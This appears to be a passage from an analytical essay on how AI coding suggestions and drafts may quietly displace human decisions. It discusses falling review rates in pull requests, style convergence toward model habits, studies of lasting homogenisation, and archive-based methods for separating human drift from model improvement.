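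Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the pull requests grew. He and colleagues cautiously estimate that AI use accounts for about a 1.5-fold increase per developer, and they attribute the rest to wider changes at the company. They treat the flat quality measures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects. The flat rates are even weaker evidence that people kept decision authority, because good code can still contain choices that no reviewer made or noticed. If a developer hands a task to an agent and the only other reviewer is an AI tool, the developer is the only person who could have controlled those choices, and the review records don't show how closely she looked.

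Open-source projects show similar signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else, compared with 59.9% of those closed without merging. Politeness may explain part of that gap, because people tend to give reasons for a refusal.

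### When the person has changed

All of these methods compare the system's text with what the person would write today without it. That comparison fails if years of suggestions have changed how she writes.

Suppose that the programmer's team again starts with a match rate of 15%, and that the model stays exactly the same for three years. The programmers gradually pick up its habits, such as its variable names and its usual way of handling errors. The match rate rises to 26% and the acceptance rate to 30%. If the company hides some suggestions at random, it will correctly find that only 4 in 100 displace anything, slightly fewer than before. But 11 of the 26 matches in every 100 suggestions exist only because of earlier suggestions. This means that about 15 in every 100 suggestions are accepted and differ from what the programmers would have written had they never used the system. That is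 as many as in the case where deference tripled, yet this case would count as better matching in the table at the start of this section.

There is some evidence that people keep habits from AI after they stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) found that people who had used ChatGPT for creative tasks over several days kept giving more uniform answers without it. On a scale where higher numbers mean more similar answers, the ChatGPT group went from 0.35 at the start to 0.39 on day 30, while a control group went from 0.36 to 0.33. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) likewise found in experiments that people given a model's strategies for generating ideas produced a narrower range of ideas, both while using the model and afterward.

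Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tracked words in science and technology podcasts and estimated how common each would have been without ChatGPT. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most strongly, 15 clearly departed from the estimate after ChatGPT's release, and most of the largest changes were increases. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate shift in unscripted speech, but cautions that many of these words may have been spreading anyway.

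*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that programmers converged on 42 as a random seed after ChatGPT's release. A seed is the number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, and almost any number will do. The finding comes from finished code, some of which AI presumably wrote, so it doesn't show that people now choose 42 on their own. The paper also found that AI can standardise how people express a solution without necessarily narrowing the strategies they choose.

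A person who considers a habit and chooses to adopt it has not lost control. But a doctor who used to ask dizzy patients to measure their blood pressure may stop without deciding to, after reading hundreds of drafts that leave out the request. The drafts have then changed her patients' care, even though each new draft now fully matches her own judgment.

An archive of old models and code can help show whether programmers have started to write more like the model or the model has improved at predicting their code. To check for the first change, the company runs the first year's model at points where programmers have recently written code without suggestions. If its match rate has risen from 15% to 26%, the programmers are probably writing more like the model. To check for the second, the company runs the current model on code from before anyone had the tool. If it matches that code much better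 than the first model did, the model has improved. The tasks have to be similar, because simpler work would also raise the match rate.

Even then, the programmers may have changed for other reasons, such as a new style guide or a general change in coding habits. One could check by comparing them with similar programmers who never had suggestions, but such people are becoming hard to find, and those who remain read code that their colleagues wrote with AI. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* concludes that firm evidence about speech would require following individuals for a long time and recording how much AI-generated language each of them encounters. For suggestions at work, a company would have to start following its programmers before it gave anyone the tool, and withhold the tool from a random group for years.
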